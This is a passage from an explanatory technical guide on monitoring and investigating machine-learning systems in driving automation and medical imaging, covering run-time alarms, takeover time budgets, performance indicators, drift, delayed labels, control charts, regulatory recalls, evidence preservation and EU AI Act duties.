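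The car can use context, such as a weather report, the humidity or warnings from other vehicles, to decide how seriously to take an alarm without adding delay. In a valley where fog puts 1 frame in 10 outside the limits, 91 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be true. On a clear day with 1 frame in 100,000 outside, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be true. But a monitor made less sensitive on clear days may miss smoke from a burning field.

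### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if there is time to act on it. The car has to recognise the problem, decide what to do and alert the driver. The driver then has to respond, and either the driver or the car has to slow the vehicle to a safe speed or stop it.

Take the Level 3 car at 80 km/h when visibility drops abruptly from 300 m to 100 m. The written limit uses a ten-second average, which takes 7.5 seconds to fall below 150 m. The other times are illustrative, apart from the driver's response, which is an average from research:

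| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the average falls below 150 m | 7.5 s | 167 m |
| Decision: the software chooses a handover | 0.5 s | 11 m |
| Alert: the sound and message reach the driver | 0.5 s | 11 m |
| Human response: the driver begins to steer or brake | 2.7 s | 60 m |
| Safe action: the driver slows to 50 km/h at 3 m/s² | 2.8 s | 50 m |
| Total | 14.0 s | 299 m |

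For the first 249 m, the car drives at 80 km/h in fog that the developer has excluded as too thick for the detector.

The average response time comes from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on handovers. In one analysis of 520 cases, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but means in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a design based on the average will leave many people too little time. A driver who needs eight seconds adds another 118 m to the distance in the table. Simulator results may also not apply on the road, where 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds.

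Takeover time here ends with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation, so the car needs to allow extra time. Researchers often test seven seconds between the request and the hazard, but some found this too short. The recommendations the review gives as examples are between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, they leave about 6 seconds beyond the takeover time, for a total of nearly 9. But if a request comes very early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

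Long time budgets also require long-range sensing. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which the handover request came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash site. At the experiment's speed of 100 km/h, the car travels 194 m in that time. In fog with 100 m of visibility, a camera can't detect the site from that distance, so the car has to request the handover because of the fog, before any obstacle is in view.

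If the monitor reacts only when the detector reports a lorry 60 m ahead, a car travelling at 80 km/h is 2.7 seconds from impact. A driver with an average takeover time would start to brake just as the car hit the lorry. The monitor would have failed even though the log recorded an alarm, because its purpose is to leave enough time for a safe response. In validation tests, the developer should count an alarm as a success only if it comes early enough for the planned response to prevent the harm.

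### Choosing a response

Preventing the system from switching on is the least disruptive response, because the driver already has control. It deals with conditions present at the start of the journey, but not with fog that the car enters an hour later.

Slowing down is often the best first response to doubt. It needs no help from the driver, and a false alarm causes only a short delay. A lorry 60 m ahead is 4.3 seconds away at 50 km/h, compared with 2.7 seconds at 80 km/h. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. The car can slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, which may help the camera recognise the object. However, a car moving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic may be hit from behind, and slowing down does not help enough if the detector never finds the lorry.

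A handover works only if the driver is ready and can do better than the system. A camera that watches the driver may show that they are not ready, but even an attentive driver finds it hard to drive in thick fog. Stopping needs no driver, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog is as dangerous to other traffic as the stationary lorry was to it. The hard shoulder is safer, though the car needs working sensors to reach it. Hospitals usually have an easier choice, since the software can withhold a doubtful result and send the scan to a radiologist, though this takes some staff time.

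The car can combine these responses. In the fog example, a one-second average of visibility falls below 150 m after 0.75 seconds, while the ten-second average takes 7.5 seconds. The car can start slowing when the one-second average crosses the limit and request a handover only if the ten-second average confirms the fog. If the driver does not respond within a set time, the car stops, on the hard shoulder if possible. A brief false reading then slows the car a little but does not trigger a handover request.

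## Monitoring performance over months and across updates

A run-time monitor works on a few seconds of driving at a time. It cannot show that the detector's miss rate rose from 1 lorry in 100 last winter to 3 in 100 this winter, because a single miss looks much the same in both years. Detecting such a change requires counts from many cars over many months, and somebody has to decide beforehand how high a count is acceptable.

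### What goes into a monitoring plan

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, makes these counts part of the safety case and calls them safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator combines a metric with a threshold and belongs to one claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the threshold hasn't been crossed. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have an indicator.

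Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as a fail-safe activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it recommends checking leading indicators against later results. For example, if late detections halve over a year but collisions do not, late detections were probably a poor leading indicator.

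For the fog limit, a plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With visibility of 150 to 400 m, the detector reports a stationary lorry at 60 m or more |
| Leading indicator | Approaches in which the detector first reports the lorry at less than 60 m, whether or not the car stops in time |
| Lagging indicator | Collisions with stationary vehicles in fog |
| Ground truth | Distance worked out afterwards from later, closer images of the same lorry |
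| Alarm limit | Five late detections in 1,000 approaches, or one collision |
| Who acts | A named safety engineer reviews the alarm within two working days; the head of safety can restrict the system without asking the sales department |
| First restriction | Lower the speed cap in fog from 80 to 60 km/h |
| Withdrawal | No operation in fog after a collision inside the limits, or if nobody has found the cause of an alarm within 14 days |
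| Return to service | A new version passes the fog tests again |

"Ground truth" means the correct answer used to check the system's output. The alarm limit is based on the same kind of arithmetic as the tests. If the true rate of late detection is 1 in 1,000, the chance of five or more late detections in 1,000 approaches is about 0.4 per cent. The restriction is also based on a calculation. A car at 60 km/h on a dry road can stop in about 32 m, so detection can happen much later.

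Ratiu and colleagues list restrictions ranging from lower speeds to closing certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. How quickly the developer must act depends on the risk and on the size of the fleet, because 100,000 cars drive more in a day than 100 cars do in a year.

The developer should set all of these entries before release, because after an alarm some people will have good commercial reasons to find the limit too strict. A written record of the entries also helps investigators. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out, UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define what "safe" means, so a developer can meet all of its own thresholds and still have set them too leniently.

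Ratiu and colleagues also raise two objections to their own proposal. Nobody can know in advance that a set of indicators is sufficient, and an alarm may come too late to prevent the loss. In response, they propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by counting collisions that no leading indicator preceded. The paper is a first sketch of the argument and does not test it on a fleet. An investigator can still apply the same check to a single crash by looking at whether any indicator changed in the months before it.

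### Three ways performance can change

A system's error rate depends on what it meets, what the right answers are and what the network computes:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\;P\big(f(x)\text{ is wrong}\mid x\big)$$

Here *x* is an input, $P(x)$ is how often it occurs and *f* is the network.

Drift in the inputs changes $P(x)$. The detector misses 20 per cent of vehicles against a low sun and 0.6 per cent of the others. Only 2 per cent of the vehicles in its test images appeared against a low sun, so its overall miss rate was about 1 per cent. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where that share is 10 per cent, the overall miss rate rises to about 2.5 per cent, even though the software has not changed.

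The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change. Suppose a road authority opens the hard shoulder to traffic at rush hour. A car stopped there used to be out of the way and is now an obstacle in a running lane, but the camera image is the same. The change in hospitals' diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic involved both kinds of drift at once.

An update replaces *f*. It can raise the error rate in one condition while lowering it in the others, and it may reach every car in the same week.

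To find out why the error rate has changed, the developer can keep a locked set of stored images with verified labels and run every version on it. The images never change, so a different score must come from the update. If the score is steady, the developer can sort recent errors by condition. If the overall error rate has risen but the rate within each condition has not, this suggests that the mix of inputs has changed. If the same version now makes more errors within a condition, the right answers may have changed, though a worn sensor or a new team of annotators would produce the same pattern. These comparisons are unreliable if the counts mix two versions, so UL 4600 requires developers to record indicator data against the configuration that produced them.

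### Correct answers that arrive late or not at all

A hospital may not learn that its software missed a small tumour until the patient's next scan a year later. This month's monitoring chart therefore shows last year's performance, possibly that of a version the hospital no longer uses.

Late crash reports cause the same problem for road vehicles. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was submitting these reports on time, covering an estimated 2.6 million vehicles (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Some crashes may never come to the attention of the manufacturer's safety staff. The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for logging and incident reporting.

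Labels can also hide a decline in performance if the cases a system misses are less likely to be labelled than the cases it flags. Suppose 50 patients a month have a condition, and a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 45 of them. Doctors follow up every flagged patient, but only one in five of the missed cases comes to light in time for the count. The hospital therefore knows of 46 cases, 45 of which the detector found, and calculates a sensitivity of 98 per cent. If the true sensitivity falls to 80 per cent, the detector finds 40 cases and misses ten, twice as many as before. Two of the missed cases come to light, so the hospital calculates a sensitivity of 95 per cent.

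Estimating how many cases the detector misses requires checking some patients it did not flag. If a radiologist rereads a random tenth of the unflagged scans, each miss found stands for about ten. But if the detector misses only five or ten cases a month, the month's sample will usually contain at most one of them. Rereading all the scans that scored just below the threshold and a smaller random share of the rest is more efficient, provided each miss found is weighted by the number of scans it represents. The sample still has to include some low-scoring scans, because otherwise the radiologist cannot find the missed cases to which the detector gave low scores.

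When staff act on alerts, successful treatment can also make a model appear less sensitive than it is. For example, a model might flag 60 of 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment might then prevent deterioration in half of those 60. The records would show 70 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 30, so its sensitivity would appear to be 43 per cent instead of 60 per cent. This error grows as treatment becomes more effective. Engineers who retrain the model on these records may cause it to rate patients like those it used to flag as low risk.

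The opposite can also happen if alerts prompt the orders that count as evidence of illness, as may have happened in tests of the newer Epic sepsis model. Both effects can occur in the same hospital, where they may partly cancel out and produce a stable but largely uninformative figure.

When a model runs silently, nobody sees its alerts, so they can't influence treatment. A hospital can practically test a new version this way while the old one remains in use. For a model already in use, the hospital can record when each alert appeared and when treatment began, and judge the model on evidence from before the treatment. Withholding alerts at random would give a cleaner comparison, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts help.

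Like a treatment, a supervising driver can prevent the outcome being monitored. If the detector misses a lorry but the driver sees it and brakes, there is no collision to reveal the miss. A Level 2 fleet with attentive drivers can therefore have a good crash record even if its detector is poor. The developer can get some of the missing labels by counting the occasions when drivers brake or steer and replaying the images from those moments.

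### How long a chart takes to raise an alarm

Assume now that the labels are complete and prompt. A detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and the hospital confirms 50 cases each month. It should find about 45 of them, give or take two or three. The hospital decides to investigate if it finds 38 or fewer. If nothing has changed, the chance of that in any month is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{38}\binom{50}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{50-k}\approx 0.003$$

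or 0.3 per cent, which amounts to one false alarm in about 26 years.

If the sensitivity drops to 80 per cent, the expected number of detections is 40, still above the alarm limit. The alarm sounds in only about 29 per cent of months, so the expected wait is 1/0.29, or about 3.5 months. The chance of six months passing without an alarm is 13 per cent. The detector now misses ten patients a month instead of five, so on average it misses about 17 additional patients before anyone investigates.

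Raising the alarm limit to 40 detections shortens the expected wait to 1.8 months, but a false alarm then comes about every three and a half years. That may be acceptable if an investigation takes an afternoon, but not if the plan requires withdrawing the detector at every alarm.

The monthly chart wastes information, because it forgets a poor month as soon as the next one begins. A cumulative sum chart keeps a running score. Each month, the hospital adds the number of misses $m_t$ and subtracts 7, which lies between the 5 misses it expects and the 10 it fears:

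$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+m_t-7)$$

An investigation starts if the score reaches 6. Ten misses in one month raise the score from 0 to 3, and eleven in the next raise it to 7, which triggers an investigation. The monthly chart requires 12 misses in a single month, so it would not trigger one in either month.

Pooling helps more. Four similar hospitals together confirm 200 cases a month and can set the alarm at 167 or fewer detections. The waits below all start from the moment the sensitivity falls, with the cumulative score at zero:

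| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Wait after a fall to 80% | Wait after a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, monthly count | 26 years | 3.5 months | 16 months |
| One hospital, cumulative sum | 25 years | 2.6 months | 8 months |
| Four hospitals pooled, monthly count | 29 years | 1.1 months | 3.3 months |

The cumulative chart improves most on the monthly chart for the smaller fall, which the monthly chart has a 46 per cent chance of missing for a whole year. But pooling assumes that performance changes in the same way at all four hospitals. If one installs a new scanner and only its sensitivity drops to 80 per cent, the pooled chart raises an alarm in about 6 per cent of months, so the expected wait is nearly a year and a half. That hospital's own chart would do much better, so it makes sense to run both. A developer with a fleet of cars has the same choice between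 one chart for all cars and separate charts for each region, camera type and weather condition.

Labels that arrive two months late add two months to every wait in the table. Frequent updates can prevent the charts from detecting a decline at all. If the developer replaces the model every month, a monthly chart at one hospital will usually not detect a fall to 80 per cent before the next version arrives.

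### Evidence and rules from medicine

Because labels arrive slowly, many researchers have tried to detect changes in the inputs instead. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers suddenly switched the model's inputs to images from another manufacturer's machines, from patients of different ages or from the emergency department. In each case, statistical tests detected a change in the model's outputs, most strongly for the different machines, and its AUC was lower.

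In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) included a naturally occurring change, the arrival of Covid-19 in chest X-rays. They found that tracking a model's accuracy was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied control charts to 100 images a day over a simulated two months. The method detected switches from chest X-rays to other X-rays, from adults to children, and from one public collection of images to another.

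Those are large changes, and a department that started sending children's X-rays to a model for adults would probably notice without a monitoring chart. A gradual change in one hospital's patients is much harder to detect. An input alarm also does not show whether patients are at risk. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors that work without labels on chest X-rays, and its title lists three things an alarm might mean. New scanner software can alter every image slightly without affecting the diagnosis. If the correct answers change but the images do not, an input monitor cannot detect the change. In practice, input alarms help staff choose which recent cases to label first.

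Reports of harm reveal a problem only after harm has occurred. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use machine learning. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) studied the reports on such devices and concluded that the existing system is not adequate for assessing their safety.

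Part of the difficulty is how the reports are coded. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, from June 2026, sorts MAUDE reports into 27 top-level categories of device problem. One category covers all software, whether hand-written or trained, so a count at that level combines frozen screens with gradual losses of sensitivity. Someone also has to suspect the device before filing a report, and a doctor who finds a missed tumour a year later may blame the first reader instead. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device works well.

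The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assesses their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that an update covered by the plan needs no new marketing application, though some modifications still need one. An investigator who finds that an update preceded a failure should therefore ask for the plan and check whether the manufacturer carried out the validation it promised.

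The FDA has published questions about measuring performance in use rather than guidance. Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025) reports that the agency asked on 30 September 2025 how developers and hospitals detect changes in inputs and outputs, with answers due by 1 December. The topics included what should trigger closer monitoring and how to respond, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out regulatory expectations. A manufacturer can therefore have an approved route for changing its model but no standard method for detecting when the model needs to change.

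### Finding out whether an update fixed a fault

The developer should first reproduce the fault in the old version. If the old version does not fail on the stored inputs from the incident, the new version's success on them does not show that the fault is fixed. The new version must also handle new examples of the same situation, because engineers may have trained it on the original ones.

An updated system also has to keep working in cases the old version handled. Suppose the old version finds 450 of 500 vehicles in stored data and the new one finds 455. The new version could be finding 20 vehicles that the old one missed but missing 15 that it found, and someone should look at those 15 before release. After release, the developer needs to check how many cars have the update, whether the changed function is switched on, and how incidents per mile compare with the earlier rate in similar conditions.

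NHTSA has had to ask most of these questions about Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. An investigation by the agency identified at least 13 crashes with one or more deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covers 2,031,220 vehicles. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be noticeable or extensive enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update, whose five parts NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

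| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers confused about which functions are active | An optional setting under which an accidental steering override also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Use away from highways | Stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and similar controls |
| Drivers who stop attending straight after switching on | More monitoring in the first moments |
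| Drivers who disengage from the task | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements |
| Alerts that are easy to overlook | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

Four months later, on 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update: nine in which the car hit something in its path, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental steering override. It also cites preliminary tests at the agency's test centre, where NHTSA obscured the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began, with or without the remedy.

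The test result is the more direct evidence, but it applies only to that condition. The 20 crashes after the update show that it did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped. Suppose, with invented mileages, that cars on Autopilot had 60 such crashes in a billion miles before the update and 20 in 500 million miles after it. The rate would have dropped from 0.06 to 0.04 per million miles. With only 20 crashes, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 0.024 to 0.062, so the update may have prevented more than half of the crashes or none.

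NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, listed separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for mileage without Autopilot. It also asked for monthly figures back to January 2021. Even these figures would not allow a conclusive comparison, because the cars without the remedy soon became few and probably untypical. Tesla reported that about 90 per cent of the vehicles had the remedy by the first quarterly report and 98.8 per cent by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

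A car can also have the update without its driver using every part of it. The setting meant to reduce confusion was off by default on cars that received the update after sale, and drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. A fair test of that setting would count only the miles driven with it on, and would allow for the likelihood that drivers who choose it are more careful. The agency asked how many cars had the setting active each week.

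Tesla also adjusted the sensitivity of the new checks after release, and it issued updates outside the recall to reduce crashes from aquaplaning and in high-speed turning lanes. If slippery-road crashes later declined, the recall might have had nothing to do with it. The agency wanted to know the expected and actual crash reduction for each of those updates, and why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

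The public cannot see Tesla's answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire first response, on 1 July 2024. The newest known document in the inquiry's file is a memo of 27 August 2024 that gave Tesla more time to submit the rest. As of October 2026, no known public document closes or upgrades the inquiry or gives a finding on whether the remedy was adequate, though this does not establish that the inquiry is still active.

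Waymo's school-bus recall is a simpler case because the company owns the cars and installed the update on all of them. Its driverless taxis had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the red lights were still flashing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was designed not to obstruct buses and could move a car out of the way. The first affected version was released on 20 August 2025, so an update may have introduced the fault.

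Waymo said it had repaired the cars by 17 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation after the company announced the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

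The strength of that reply depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met in those months. Total mileage is a poor substitute for that count, because school buses do not run during the holidays. Citations are also selective labels, because a violation can be cited only if a witness or camera catches it. Waymo could give a better answer by searching its recordings for every encounter with a stopped school bus and reporting how many the cars handled correctly.

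Regulators sometimes accept that a fix is good enough. In April 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of a Tesla feature that moves parked cars by smartphone, after Tesla issued software updates to improve the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. The incidents had been rare and minor, with no reported injuries. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

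## Preserving evidence and reconstructing the event

Comparing versions, seasons or hospitals is possible only if somebody kept the data. Reconstructing the last minute before a crash also depends on saved data, which nobody can collect afterwards.

### What the system has to record beforehand

The developer decides during design what an investigator will be able to find out. Each missing record makes two different accidents look the same:

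| Record | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software, model and settings, including the decision threshold | Engineers replay the crash on a version that behaves differently |
| Inputs, or enough to rebuild them | Nobody can tell a bad image from a weak detector |
| Outputs with their scores, including those below the threshold | A lorry that scored 0.4 looks like one the detector never noticed |
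| Mode changes and the reason for each | Nobody can tell who was steering |
| Alerts, with the time of each | The driver and the developer disagree, and neither can prove anything |
| The state of each monitor, including "unavailable" | A check that was not running looks like a check that passed |
| Pedal, steering and other human actions | The driver's braking looks like the system's |
| Synchronised time | Nobody can tell whether the alert came before the braking |

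Images take up the most space. Eight cameras that each produce 30 images a second, at 2 MB an image, fill 1.7 TB in an hour. The detector's boxes and scores for the same images need less than 1 GB. A car can therefore store these outputs for a long time, but it usually has to hold images in a rolling buffer and save them when a trigger occurs. Compression saves space, but the detector may score a compressed image differently from the original. The developer should measure that difference before relying on compressed images as evidence.

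Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), a small memory that saves basic readings around a crash. UN Regulation No. 160 sets requirements for EDRs. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

| | EDR | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | How the car moved | Whether the system or the driver was in control |
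| What it stores | Speed, accelerator, braking, change of speed in the impact | Switching on and off, requests to take over, overrides, emergency manoeuvres, software version |
| What starts a record | An airbag deploys, or the speed changes by about 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds | Each listed event, with or without a crash |
| Period | About five seconds before the impact | At least 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use |
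| Time | Fractions of a second, counted from the impact | Date and clock time, to within a second |

Neither device has to store images or the detector's scores, so their combined records can show that the system was driving and did not brake, but not whether it detected the lorry. The EDR's trigger also works poorly for collisions with pedestrians. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 30 km/h, the car slows by only about 1 km/h, and the recorder may save nothing unless the car has a pedestrian-protection device that also triggers it. Developers therefore need their own trigger for such collisions. As with ISO 21448, investigators need the version of each regulation that applied to the car, which for regulations is the version that applied when the car was approved.

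### A driver's account and a pedal reading in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed someone inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

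A log that recorded only "on" and "off" would have supported the driver's account and left out the most important fact. Investigators need separate records of which mode was active and who was controlling the speed, because a driver can override the speed control without ending the mode.

Fortune took the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame. That seems reasonable as an explanation of the speed, but the data do not show why the driver accelerated. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported that the driver said he had passed out and that nobody had applied the brake. He might also have mistaken one pedal for the other, or the pedal sensor might have been wrong. Medical evidence could help establish whether he passed out, and a bench test could check the sensor.

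Tesla is a party to the investigation, so an independent check on the car's data is valuable. A security camera recorded the car's path. If the footage showed the car covering the 12.5 m between two driveways in 0.4 seconds, for example, its speed would have been about 70 mph, regardless of the speed in the car's log. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### What to secure first

Computer investigators have long collected the evidence that disappears soonest before anything else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose such an order of volatility for AI systems. They had language models and software agents mainly in mind, so the car in the middle column is a translation:

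| Evidence, most volatile first | In the car | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Values inside the processor during a calculation | The detector's features | At the next image |
| The complete input as the model received it | The prepared image | At the next image, unless the car saves it |
| Messages in transit | Commands to the brakes, video to a remote operator | At once, unless something captures them |
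| Working memory of the computer | The list of objects the car is tracking | When the computer restarts |
| Logs | Boxes, scores, alerts | When new entries overwrite them |
| Reference data that the system looks up | The map | At the next map update |
| Records of the system's actions | Planned and completed manoeuvres | When new entries overwrite them |
| The model's parameters | The installed network | At the next software update |
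| Training data and development history | Images, labels, development log | Usually after years, at the developer |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun would start with the most volatile evidence within the investigator's reach, even if more durable evidence would prove more. They consider recovering the evidence in the top row largely aspirational unless the developer has built in a way to capture it. The evidence in the bottom rows often explains the most about the cause, but the people first affected by an accident can rarely get it.

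The main task in the first hour is to prevent the loss of evidence. Someone should disconnect the car from the mobile network so that an update cannot replace the software. Whether to switch the car off is a harder decision, because cutting the power erases the working memory, but a car that stays on may overwrite its logs. A developer can avoid this problem by building in a "preserve" command that copies everything to protected storage.

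After copying a file, the investigator computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and records everyone who handles the copy. This works for parameters and training data, which stay fixed. A map or a set of reference documents keeps changing, so a copy records only its state at one moment. The hardest case is a model on a company's server, because the company may replace the model between the accident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a capability they describe as missing, "model version attestation", which is a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed output and the exact version and settings that produced it.

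Witnesses belong near the top of the list as well. Staff forget, and they also leave.

### What each level of access allows

Two investigators may reach different conclusions about the same crash because they have different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, which would apply to the missed lorry roughly as follows.

An investigator with black-box access can observe only the system's inputs, outputs and their timing. A safety group could, for example, buy the model of car involved in an accident and drive it towards a dummy lorry in fog. If it brakes late in 15 of 20 runs, the group can conclude that cars of this kind tend to brake late in these conditions, but not that the car in the accident braked late, particularly if the manufacturer has updated the software since.

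Grey-box access adds the logs, settings and records of how the system ran, but not the network's parameters or training data. An operator that bought its taxis from another company might have this level of access. It can establish that the detector gave the lorry a score of 0.4, that the threshold was 0.5 and that no alert followed, but it cannot find out why the score was 0.4. It can also test the parts it holds to rule out the map or a monitor as the cause.

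White-box access includes the parameters, the training data and the programs that produced the model. The developer can run the same image through the same network, compare the parameters with an earlier version, and look for training images of pale lorries in fog. The results can support a much stronger claim about cause. But when a method traces an output to particular training examples, Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators, not proof, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

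Investigators often have access to only some parts of a system, such as the parameters without the training data. Terms for levels of access also vary. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, use "white box" for access to the source code and "grey box" for a compiled model whose use of memory the investigator can observe. A report should therefore list the items its investigators held instead of relying on these labels. Schneider and Breitinger also explain that source code and training data cannot replace the saved parameters, because a second training run produces a different network. Training starts from random values, takes the data in random order and runs on hardware that does not always add numbers in the same way.

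Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their scheme as a preliminary framework and illustrate it with an invented case, in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Nobody has yet evaluated it on real investigations. Its confidence levels are judgements, but its advice to match each claim to the available evidence seems sound.

### Finding the records

The Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC) of Staeves and colleagues helps investigators know what to ask for. It sorts possible records into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use.

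Staeves and colleagues tested the list on the public docket of the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe collision. They found 30 AI-related records in its 44 items, and each record fitted a category. Twenty-six came under governance: policies, training of the vehicle operators, test procedures, audits and descriptions of the system. The other four were sensor data, video and the system's outputs from the drive. None came from data collection, data preparation or model training.

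A major investigation produced a detailed public account without publishing any training data or parameters. Staeves and colleagues chose this docket because it touched several stages, but a single docket does not show that the list is complete or that training data would have been useless. Its contents may only reflect what investigators in 2018 thought to request.

According to FALC, established forensic methods can determine what a system did, when an abnormal behaviour first appeared and who was responsible for a decision. Investigators need new methods to link an action to the input that caused it and to work out what a model can do by examining it. Staeves and colleagues therefore advise starting the analysis with governance documents and examining the model only as a last resort. This is compatible with the order of volatility, which requires collecting the most short-lived evidence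 first, if the investigator secures the car's memory before reading the documents.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

For some systems, European law will set a minimum for these records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 12 of the AI Act, under which high-risk systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. Article 19 requires providers, in most cases the developers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short, because a hospital that learns of a missed tumour at the next annual scan could find that the logs have been deleted.

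Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, under a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. This limit falls to ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents.

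Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. A provider that urgently needs to repair a fleet can save a complete copy of the old version, notify the authorities and then send out the repair.

The duties do not cover cars and aircraft, which the Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves to their own safety laws. Those laws are to take the Act's requirements into account later. The duties do cover learned safety components in, for example, the management of road traffic or the supply of electricity. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have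 their own EU safety rules.

### Rebuilding the event

Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h in fog, on a dry road, hits a stationary lorry with a pale trailer. The investigators have the images, the logs and the exact software the car was running.

They start with the clocks. The brake controller recorded the impact at 14:03:22.40 and the camera computer recorded it at 14:03:20.10, so the camera's clock was 2.30 seconds behind. A bump in the road ten minutes earlier appears in both logs with a difference of 2.24 seconds, which means that the gap was growing by 0.01 seconds every 100 seconds. The investigators can now convert any camera time $t$ to brake-controller time:

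$$t_{\text{brake}} = t + 2.30 - 0.0001\,(t_{\text{impact}} - t)$$

Here $t_{\text{impact}}$ is the time of the impact on the camera's clock. Without the correction, investigators would place the car 51 m from its actual position when a given image was taken. If they can match the events only to within 0.05 seconds, they also cannot tell which of two events 0.03 seconds apart came first.

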